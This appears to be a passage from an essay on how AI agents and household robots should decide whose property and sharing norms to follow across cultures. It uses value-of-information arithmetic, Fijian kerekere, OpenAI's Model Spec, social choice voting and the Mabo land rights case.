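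A robot that treats everything without an owner as available would also make mistakes. Espinoza notes that in many Indigenous communities, a sacred site or a hunting ground may be a place that no one can own, yet outsiders are not free to take it. The robot's information can also be incomplete. Anthropologists have reported a rule that gives a hunted animal to the owner of the first weapon to strike it, even if somebody else used the weapon. A camera that recorded only who threw the spear would not show who owned it, and so who should get the animal under that rule.

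**A wrong guess about the society** can spoil the answers of a model that knows every society perfectly. Suppose that a robot thinks there is a probability *q* that Achuar norms apply to a plot and that otherwise American norms do. The probability that a person there would name the first possessor is then

$$0.38q+0.80(1-q)$$

This stays above one half until *q* passes 0.71, so a robot that is 60 percent sure it is dealing with an Achuar garden will still name whoever arrived first. Another thousand Achuar judgments would make the figure of 0.38 more precise but would not change *q*. Better maps of community land might help, but a family that has moved to Quito may keep some of its customs and drop others. No survey of the Achuar can show which customs that family has kept, so the robot has to ask them.

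### When a robot should ask

A question is worth asking when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the harm the mistake would do, is greater than the cost of the question:

$$p\times H>c$$

Suppose a robot is about to move a cup from the table to the sink. There is a 30 percent chance that somebody still wants it, and a mistake would waste a minute of that person's time. Asking first would take half a minute of somebody's attention. Moving the cup without asking wastes an expected 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 minutes, which is less than the 0.5 minutes needed to ask, so the robot should move it without asking.

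Later the robot is clearing out a shed and finds a cracked wooden carving. The robot is 95 percent sure that nobody wants it. But the owner could never replace the carving, so we might put the harm at 1,000 minutes. The expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 minutes, a hundred times the half minute we count for asking. The robot should ask even if it is 99.9 percent sure. These numbers are invented, but the harms differ so much that quite different numbers would lead to the same decisions.

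The robot that Hashimoto and colleagues tested chooses what to ask about based only on its uncertainty. It would ask about a cup it was unsure about, but might not ask about a carving it was confident about. *Value of Information* (2026) criticises methods that overlook differences in stakes, and gives a more general form of the rule. The agent estimates how much better its expected result would be if it heard an answer before acting, taking into account the possible answers. It then subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the remaining benefit is positive.

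The rule depends on the robot's estimate of *p*, and a pooled model underestimates *p* where errors are most likely. In the worked example, the pooled model estimates a 22 percent chance of error everywhere, so the robot asks only when the harm is more than 4.5 times the burden of asking. Its actual chance of contradicting an Achuar villager is 62 percent, so it should ask once the harm exceeds 1.6 times that burden. When the harm falls between these two thresholds, the robot makes mistakes in the village that it could have avoided by asking. The compression that Eriksson and colleagues found in language models' estimates of manners could have a similar effect, if a model that underestimates how much societies differ also underestimates its chance of being wrong abroad.

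Instead of asking, a robot can sometimes act and let people object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that compares these two options, and reports that the assistant completed tasks more successfully and with fewer questions than the methods it was tested against. Acting first works for the cup, which the robot can put back, but not for the carving or in places where people keep quiet when someone takes their things.

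The burden of a question also depends on how many other questions the robot has asked. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents with several tasks that all rely on one person's attention. Looking further for the answer takes the agent's time but leaves the person free to help with something else. So a robot could check the back of the carving for a name before it interrupts anyone.

A general question can be worth asking even when a particular one isn't. Asking "May I clear away cups when people leave the table?" takes half a minute, the same as asking about one cup. If the answer prevents the same expected loss of 0.3 minutes each time, then by the second cup it has saved more time than the question took.

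### Where asking fails

The rule assumes that the person who answers is entitled to decide and gives an honest answer. Neither is always true.

Suppose the carving belongs to the father's daughter, Rosa, who works abroad, and he tells the robot so. Hashimoto and colleagues' system has a list of possible owners, and if the user names somebody who isn't on it, the system is instructed to normally mark nobody on the list as an owner. The carving would then have no recorded owner, although the father has just named her. Hashimoto and colleagues leave handling new people to future work. A better system would add Rosa to the list, send her a message and continue with the rest of the shed while it waited for her reply.

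If a group owns the thing, one member's permission may not be enough. Suppose the carving belonged jointly to all 119 households in Tamboruna. Asking every household would take about 60 minutes of people's time, which is more than the expected harm of 50 minutes. If the robot followed the rule literally, it would throw the carving away without asking anyone. This is absurd, because the robot can leave the carving in the shed. The rule compares only asking and acting, so it needs a third option of leaving things as they are whenever waiting would do little harm. If the robot does have to act, it should first ask who can speak for the group. In San Lorenzo, where people disagreed about who could let an outsider record Maria's songs, they might not agree on that either.

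A direct question can also be rude. If a man has borrowed his brother-in-law's tools for twenty years, asking the owner whether the man has permission suggests that the robot suspects him of stealing. That offense matters more than the half minute it takes to answer. A robot that will live with the family for years should probably learn about such arrangements early, when it is plainly asking as a newcomer and not accusing anyone in particular.

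The hardest case is a question that people can only answer with yes, as often happens where demand sharing is the custom. Suppose that a neighbour wants to borrow a machete and the robot asks the owner whether he minds. There is a 40 percent chance that he does, but even then he will say "take it" nine times out of ten. If he doesn't mind, he will always say so. After he agrees, the chance that he minds is

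$$\frac{0.4\times 0.9}{0.4\times 0.9+0.6\times 1}=0.375$$

The robot has learned almost nothing from the owner's answer. Before it asked, the chance of lending the machete against his wishes was 0.40, and if it follows his answer, the chance is 0.36. Asking is worth only 0.04 × *H*, a tenth of what the simple rule assumes. Suppose the harm *H* is ten minutes and asking takes half a minute. The simple rule values the question at 4 minutes, so the robot asks, but the question is really worth 0.4 minutes, less than the time it takes. Asking may even make things worse, because the owner has now agreed aloud and will find it harder to complain.

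The robot would do better to ask a question that the owner can answer without refusing anybody. Before the neighbour comes, it could ask the owner privately whether he will need the machete tomorrow. If he says he has a garden to clear, the robot can truthfully give the neighbour that reason for not lending it.

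## Whose norms an AI agent should follow

Where people can hardly refuse a request, a neighbour who asks to borrow a machete has a claim to borrow it. A robot that helps the owner find a good reason to keep the machete takes the owner's side by helping him avoid that claim. Its designers have to decide whether it should do this, and therefore whose norms it should follow. They also need to know how much harm a wrong choice would do.

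### When a foreign norm wrongs someone

Premise 4, that a property model wrongs people when it applies another society's norms to them, is too broad. A machine wrongs a person only if it deprives her of something she has a claim to. A robot in Fransfontein that says "thank you" for a cup of sugar sounds odd, but nobody loses anything.

This makes the premise hard to test, because what she has a claim to depends on the norms. Someone who thinks owners everywhere may refuse any request will say the passing neighbour never had a claim to James's goat. One way to avoid this problem is to look at what people have relied on. A man who has given away meat for years did so expecting to ask for some when he had none. If a machine then refuses him under a rule that neither he nor the person holding the meat accepts, he has kept his side of an arrangement and gets nothing for it, which even a firm believer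 in private property can see is a loss.

The argument works only where people share the norm. In Tamboruna, the elders and the young families disagree over resting plots, so a robot that sided with either group would apply a rule that some villagers hold. It might treat the others unfairly, but it would not impose a foreign norm.

The clearest wrong an AI agent can commit is taking what someone owns. For example, a robot that assumes unfarmed, untitled land is free to use might clear a plot that an elder has left fallow. He would lose both the fruit and years of soil recovery.

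A machine can also refuse to share something its owner is obliged to share. Suppose a kitchen assistant in Fransfontein turns away a child who has come for sugar. It has denied the child's family something they could count on, even though it has taken nothing from them. It has also harmed the woman who owns the sugar, because the neighbours will think she refused and may refuse her next time.

Exposing an owner to claims she had evaded is harder to judge. If the assistant truthfully tells a visitor that there are two bags of sugar in the locked cupboard, the visitor might say that it has only corrected the owner's stinginess. But the owner let the assistant see inside the cupboard so that it could help her, and it told the person she was hiding the sugar from. That is a breach of confidence even if she was wrong to hide the sugar. Premise 4 doesn't cover this case, because a model could understand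 the local norms of ownership and sharing perfectly and still tell the visitor.

Some people might welcome a norm from another culture. Tia, who shops at the expensive store to avoid carrying groceries past her neighbours, might be glad of a lock that kept them out so that she didn't have to refuse them herself. If she chose the lock knowing what it did, she wouldn't be wronged, though her neighbours could still complain.

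Villagers would also find it harder to correct a product than a tourist, because a company on another continent wrote the product's rules. If the product turns children away from every kitchen in the village, they will eventually stop asking, and the custom will end without anyone in the village deciding to end it. This could be a serious harm even if each refusal was trivial.

Premise 4 is therefore true only in a narrower form. Applying a foreign norm wrongs people when it deprives them of something they could count on under their shared norms and they haven't agreed to the change. The company that sold the machine is mostly responsible, at least once it knows about the problem.

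### One storeroom, two countries

Suppose an extended family has 15 adults in a village in Fiji and eight in Auckland, New Zealand. They share a storeroom in the village, where an AI assistant keeps the inventory, answers messages and controls the lock. Mere, who lives in Auckland, keeps an outboard motor in the storeroom for her visits and has told the assistant that nobody may take it without asking her.

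One Friday Mere's cousin Jone, who fishes for a living, writes that his motor has failed and asks to borrow hers for a week. Mere isn't answering her phone. Her uncle Tomasi set up the assistant, and for years relatives have asked him when they wanted something from the storeroom. Under the Fijian custom of kerekere, Mere could hardly refuse Jone.

| Whose norms the assistant follows | What it does on Friday |
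|---|---|
| The law where the motor is | Keeps the motor until Mere agrees |
| The owner's community | Lends it if her community is the village, but not if it is Auckland |
| The user's instructions | Depends on whether the user is Mere, Jone or Tomasi |
| The household's own practice | Asks Tomasi |
| The developer's universal default | Keeps the motor until the recorded owner agrees, as it would in any country |
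| A vote | Depends on how it counts the votes |

### The law where the thing is

When a dispute over a physical object crosses borders, courts usually apply the *lex situs*, the law of the place where the object was when it supposedly changed hands. In the English case *Winkworth v Christie, Manson & Woods* (1980), thieves stole Japanese works of art from a man's house in England. Someone bought them in Italy and sent them to London for auction. The judge held that Italian law determined whether the buyer had become the owner, even though the theft and the auction were in England.

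This rule is useful because anyone can apply it without knowing the family. The motor is in Fiji, so Fijian law applies whatever passports the cousins hold. An assistant that ignored the law could also get its users into trouble.

But the law is a poor guide to what relatives may ask of one another. Farrelly and Vudiniabola found that Fijians ignored the legal limit on kerekere, and an assistant that enforced such a limit would block much of the family's use of the storeroom. The lex situs mainly settles who owns the motor and leaves lending to the owner. If Mere died, a court would probably use the law of her home country to decide who inherited the motor. The rule also helps little with things that have no clear location, such as a recording of a garden song on a server.

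### The owner's community or the user's instructions

Following the norms of the owner's community makes sense because she probably acquired her things, and made her promises, with those norms in mind. Mere grew up in the village and has asked relatives there for many things herself. But she now belongs to two communities, and the rule doesn't specify which one's norms to follow. The rule would also let her escape kerekere by moving to Auckland and still ask her cousins for things whenever she came home.

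The assistant could do what its user tells it instead of guessing a community's norms. This respects people's own decisions, and Mere's instruction was clear. But the approach is hard to apply in a shared storeroom, which has several users.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, shows how the difficulty arises. It ranks instructions by source, starting with the company's fixed rules, then its adjustable rules, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then those of users. Guidelines, which the context can override without anyone saying so, come last. When two instructions have equal rank, the later one prevails. If Mere and Jone are both ordinary users, a literal reading would let Jone cancel Mere's instruction by writing after her.

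OpenAI surely didn't intend this. Another of its rules requires an assistant to stay within an agreed scope of action, which only the original user or developer can change. This would protect Mere if she had set up the assistant, but Tomasi did. Because he configured the lock, he would then control a motor he didn't buy.

### What the household already does

An assistant that followed the family's own practice would ask Tomasi. He knows things that no law or survey records, such as whether Jone brought the nets back torn last year. The relatives have also tested this practice on one another for years and could change it when it caused trouble.

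But a practice covers only the cases that have come up. This one may have developed from sharing nets and tarpaulins, and perhaps nobody has ever asked for something as expensive as a motor. The relatives in Auckland may also have said nothing because they were too far away to notice, not because they agreed.

### One default for every country

A developer could instead build in one rule for all its customers, such as releasing an item only with the recorded owner's consent. Engineers could test such a rule thoroughly, and users would know what to expect. A thief couldn't get round it by claiming that local custom allowed him to take the motor.

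However, this default is not neutral, because it treats the right to exclude others as the core of ownership. Some legal theorists reject that view, and it describes life in Fransfontein poorly.

"Knowing how" to do something may not mean the same thing in every language. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, discuss a person who has never skied but has learned about it from books and videos. In an earlier survey, 68 percent of Japanese speakers and 19 percent of English speakers said that this person knew how to ski. When a person had gained the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training, 17 percent of Japanese speakers and 79 percent of English speakers said that the person knew how to sing well.

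Mizumoto and colleagues attribute these differences to the two languages' concepts of knowing how, though the two groups differ in more than language. If words for "own" differ in a similar way, which these surveys didn't test, a developer would have to choose whether an assistant should give the same answers in Fijian and English or follow each language's usage. Giving the same answers would misuse the word in at least one of the languages. Following each language's usage might mean telling Jone that the motor was partly his and telling Mere that it was hers alone.

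OpenAI combines a universal default with some local variation. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) states that AI should respect local laws and reflect cultural norms and values, and describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. In OpenAI's own consumer products, adaptation to a country may override only guidelines, except where the law requires more, so local law outranks local custom. An assistant adapted to Fiji could treat kerekere as a guideline, but Mere's explicit instruction would override it.

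Several rules in the *Model Spec* would help in the storeroom. OpenAI tells its models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse and that disturb users and others as little as possible. The models also may not enforce law or morality, so the assistant shouldn't report Jone for asking. Other rules fit less well, such as the one against messaging a user's colleague on the model's own initiative to settle a quarrel. Under that rule, the assistant might need permission before it contacted other relatives about the motor.

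If two of the company's fixed rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. Doing nothing may be sensible for a chatbot, but if a lock stays shut, Mere gets what she asked for and Jone is left without a motor. When instructions are ambiguous, the model should generally assume that users want what "an average, reasonable human being" wants. But an average of Fijian and New Zealand views on what a cousin may borrow might describe few people in either country.

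### Counting votes

A vote would give everyone a say and settle the disagreement openly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, recommend that developers learn from *social choice theory*, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. They want developers to state who gives feedback on a model, what form it takes, and how it is combined. Ideally, everyone the system affects would have a say. For the storeroom, this might include Jone's children, who are too young to vote and would need somebody to represent them.

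Suppose the family votes on a standing rule for things that one relative keeps in the storeroom. The options are that the owner decides each time, that any relative in need may borrow an item for a week, or that Tomasi decides. The relatives' rankings, shown below, follow a pattern of votes that Conitzer and colleagues use as an example.

| Number of relatives | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
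|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Owner decides | Anyone may borrow | Tomasi decides |
| 4 | Owner decides | Tomasi decides | Anyone may borrow |
| 9 | Anyone may borrow | Tomasi decides | Owner decides |
| 4 | Tomasi decides | Owner decides | Anyone may borrow |
| 2 | Tomasi decides | Anyone may borrow | Owner decides |

Three respectable ways of counting these votes produce three different winners. The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Tomasi wins with 25 points, ahead of free borrowing with 24 and the owner with 20. An *instant runoff* removes the option with the fewest first places, Tomasi, and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. The owner then beats free borrowing 12 to 11.

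The third method, *ranked pairs*, compares two options at a time. The owner beats free borrowing by 12 to 11, free borrowing beats Tomasi by 13 to 10, and Tomasi beats the owner by 15 to 8, so the results go in a circle. The method breaks the circle by ignoring the narrowest victory, so free borrowing wins.

No method of combining people's preferences about norms is perfect. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, every method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking either breaks at least one of a few modest conditions or lets one person dictate the result. One condition is that the group's preference between two options shouldn't depend on how people rank a third. Whoever chooses the method may therefore determine whose norms an AI agent follows.

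Developers who train language models on human ratings have already made such a choice, often without meaning to. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual method, which learns a single score for each answer, ranks answers as a Borda count would, at least with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. This method favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. A model that learned from this family's votes would put Tomasi in charge, although that was the first choice of only six of the 23 relatives. This may partly explain why the language models Xiao and colleagues tested divided ownership more evenly than people did, but nobody has shown that it does.

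Adding a near-duplicate option can also change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, that any relative may borrow for up to eight days, and everyone ranks it just below borrowing for a week. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, borrowing for a week now wins with 47 points, while Tomasi gets 35 and the owner 32, even though nobody has changed their mind about the original options. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates are common when language models generate the answers that people compare.

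Voters may exaggerate as well. Suppose three relatives each say how many days Jone may have the motor, and the assistant takes the average. Two say six and Mere says three, so Jone gets five days. If Mere says zero instead, he gets four, which is closer to what she wants. If the assistant takes the middle answer, Mere gains nothing by exaggerating, because the result is six whatever she says. But two relatives would then have lent out Mere's motor over her objection.

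The main problem with voting on property is that other people can outvote the owner, which ownership is largely meant to prevent. Even under kerekere, Jone has to ask the owner for the motor. Votes are better suited to things the family owns together, or to general rules that everyone has agreed to decide by vote.

Conitzer and colleagues also consider giving separate AI systems to groups that disagree. An assistant in Auckland could represent Mere and one in the village could represent Jone, but the storeroom would still have only one lock. The researchers warn that such systems could come into conflict.

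### Three kinds of pluralism

*Pluralistic alignment* is the attempt to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three forms of it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A *steerable* model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when asked. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a given population does.

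If Jone only asked whether he was entitled to the motor, a chatbot could explain in a few paragraphs how his relatives in the village and in Auckland would probably see the matter. But the assistant also has to open the lock or leave it shut, and neither action represents both views.

Steering the assistant towards one perspective would produce a decision, but only after somebody had chosen between Mere's perspective and Jone's. Matching the family's distribution of views would be worse. If 15 of the 23 relatives would lend the motor, the assistant would open the lock on 15 out of 23 requests, chosen at random. Jone would only have to ask three times to have a

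$$1-\left(\tfrac{8}{23}\right)^3\approx 0.96$$

chance of getting it. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness of this kind is unsuitable where a system's behaviour needs tight control.

The three forms are more useful before the assistant acts, each at a different stage. The assistant can explain each cousin's view to the other, follow a perspective the family has agreed on, and estimate how many relatives will object. But its final act can't be pluralistic in all three ways.

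*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the question of how a model should respond to disagreement from whose judgments define success. The judges could be people in general, the people of one country or region, or a smaller group. For the storeroom, the right group is probably a family of 23, which no public benchmark will cover.

### Combining the rules

None of the six rules is good enough alone, but a designer can use each for a limited purpose. The law would limit what the assistant itself may do, but the assistant wouldn't enforce the law against other people. Within those limits, the family's practice would govern the things they share, and they could vote to change it. If something belongs to one person, her explicit instruction would override the family's practice. The developer's default would apply only when nobody had given any guidance.

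On Friday, the assistant would hold Mere's motor and keep trying to reach her. It would tell Jone that it couldn't release the motor until it heard from Mere, and offer to ask Tomasi whether anyone else had one to spare. Mere also wouldn't have to refuse Jone herself, because Jone could blame the assistant.

Jone could fairly object that this favours Auckland's norms, since he loses a weekend's fishing while Mere loses nothing. But if the assistant waits, it can still lend the motor on Sunday, whereas if it lends the motor now and the motor sinks in the lagoon, it can't undo the loss. The same reasoning favours the person asking when the item is cheap and the need is immediate, so a child who has come for sugar should get it unless the owner has said otherwise. If Jone needed the motor to take a sick child to hospital, the assistant should open the lock at once, because Mere would almost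 certainly agree, whichever community's norms she follows.

### Does this assign people a culture?

A critic might object that the assistant should not assume Jone follows Fijian custom. He might dislike kerekere, and Mere might be more traditional than he is.

Some evidence suggests that language models hold people to customs they don't want to follow. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, gave models scenarios in which a local custom conflicted with a personal preference. For example, a dinner guest in India could either wait for the host or start eating while the food was hot. Even when both people preferred to ignore the custom, the larger models allowed it only 26 percent of the time on average.

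The models' answers also favored personal preference more in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings than in most of Asia, the Middle East and some Pacific islands. An assistant with this tendency might let a cousin in Auckland do as she likes but hold a cousin in the village to tradition.

Borah and colleagues asked 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States what they would do themselves and what would be appropriate. Like the models, the participants mostly followed the custom. They allowed the personal preference in 19 to 42 percent of their answers, depending on the country and the question. Models from the Qwen, GPT and Llama families followed custom more than the participants did, while OLMo followed it less.

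The results also depended heavily on the wording of the question. A small Mistral model allowed the preference in less than 1 percent of its answers on the main test, but in 43 percent when the researchers asked what it would personally do. The scenarios also concern etiquette, not borrowing, and GPT-4o wrote the preferences. So the study shows that some models enforce custom more than people do in some conditions, but not that models do so in general.

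The human participants disagreed most when judging scenarios set in their own country, which supports the critic more directly. People who know a custom well may know many exceptions to it. The models were poor at predicting which scenarios would divide people, with a best correlation of only 0.24.

This is a good reason not to infer Jone's norms from his nationality, but a much weaker reason to ignore norms that he and his relatives have stated. "Ask Tomasi about the nets" describes this family, not Fijians in general. An assistant that refused to consider culture at all would fall back on its developer's default, which also comes from a particular culture. An assistant can instead use what it knows about Fiji to decide what to ask the family, and then act on their answers.

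### Custom that favours the powerful

An assistant that follows the household's practice gives Tomasi a lot of power. He might lend freely to his sons and refuse a niece who married someone he dislikes. If she has stopped asking, the assistant's log will contain no refusals, and the practice will look harmonious. Elders may defend a custom because it benefits them, as the younger families in Tamboruna suspect.

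The assistant could reduce this problem without taking over the family. It could let every member see and collect her own things without going through Tomasi, and ask members privately whether they accept the current practice. If the family voted, each adult's vote could count equally, so that exchanging two voters' ballots would not change the result. Social choice theorists call this condition *anonymity*.

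These measures would limit Tomasi's power over the niece's belongings, but not over things the family owns together. To go further, the developer would have to decide which customs were unjust. It should sometimes do so, for instance if a family told the assistant to keep a widow's own savings from her. But outsiders who override a custom to protect a community's weaker members can also harm them, as critics of the Australian welfare restrictions feared. A developer should probably protect each person's access to what is plainly theirs and leave most disputes about generosity to the family.

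### When the law has dispossessed the owners

The third objection is to treating the law as a limit on the assistant, because the law may be how someone originally took the land.

The Meriam people of the Torres Strait, whose turtle hunters appear in the research on food sharing, have long owned gardens under their own rules. Queensland annexed their islands in 1879, and under Australian law as most lawyers then understood it, this made the Crown the owner of all the land. Eddie Mabo and four other Meriam people challenged this in court in 1982. In 1985, Queensland's parliament passed an act to retrospectively abolish any land rights they might have had, but the High Court of Australia held the act invalid in 1988.

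In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), the High Court of Australia decided by six to one that the Meriam people were entitled to possess and use nearly all of the land on the Murray Islands. It rejected the idea that Australia had legally belonged to nobody before the British came. An AI assistant that followed the law of the place where the land is located would probably have called the islanders' gardens Crown land in May 1992 and Meriam land in June, though the same families tended them throughout.

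The judges held that Australian law could recognise *native title*, whose content comes from a people's own laws and customs. They also held that governments could extinguish this title by granting the land to others. Many Indigenous Australians had already lost their land in this way, and Australian law still upholds that loss.

An assistant can record both the legal owner of land and the people who claim it by custom, and tell anyone who asks about both. But it can't act as a court and set aside a legal title whenever somebody claims an older right, because such claims can conflict with one another and some are false.

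An AI agent should be particularly careful about acts that would make a later claim harder to prove. Native title depends on a continuing connection with the land, so old gardens and boundary marks can be evidence. A robot that cleared them on the registered owner's instructions might be acting legally but could destroy evidence the customary owners would need in court.
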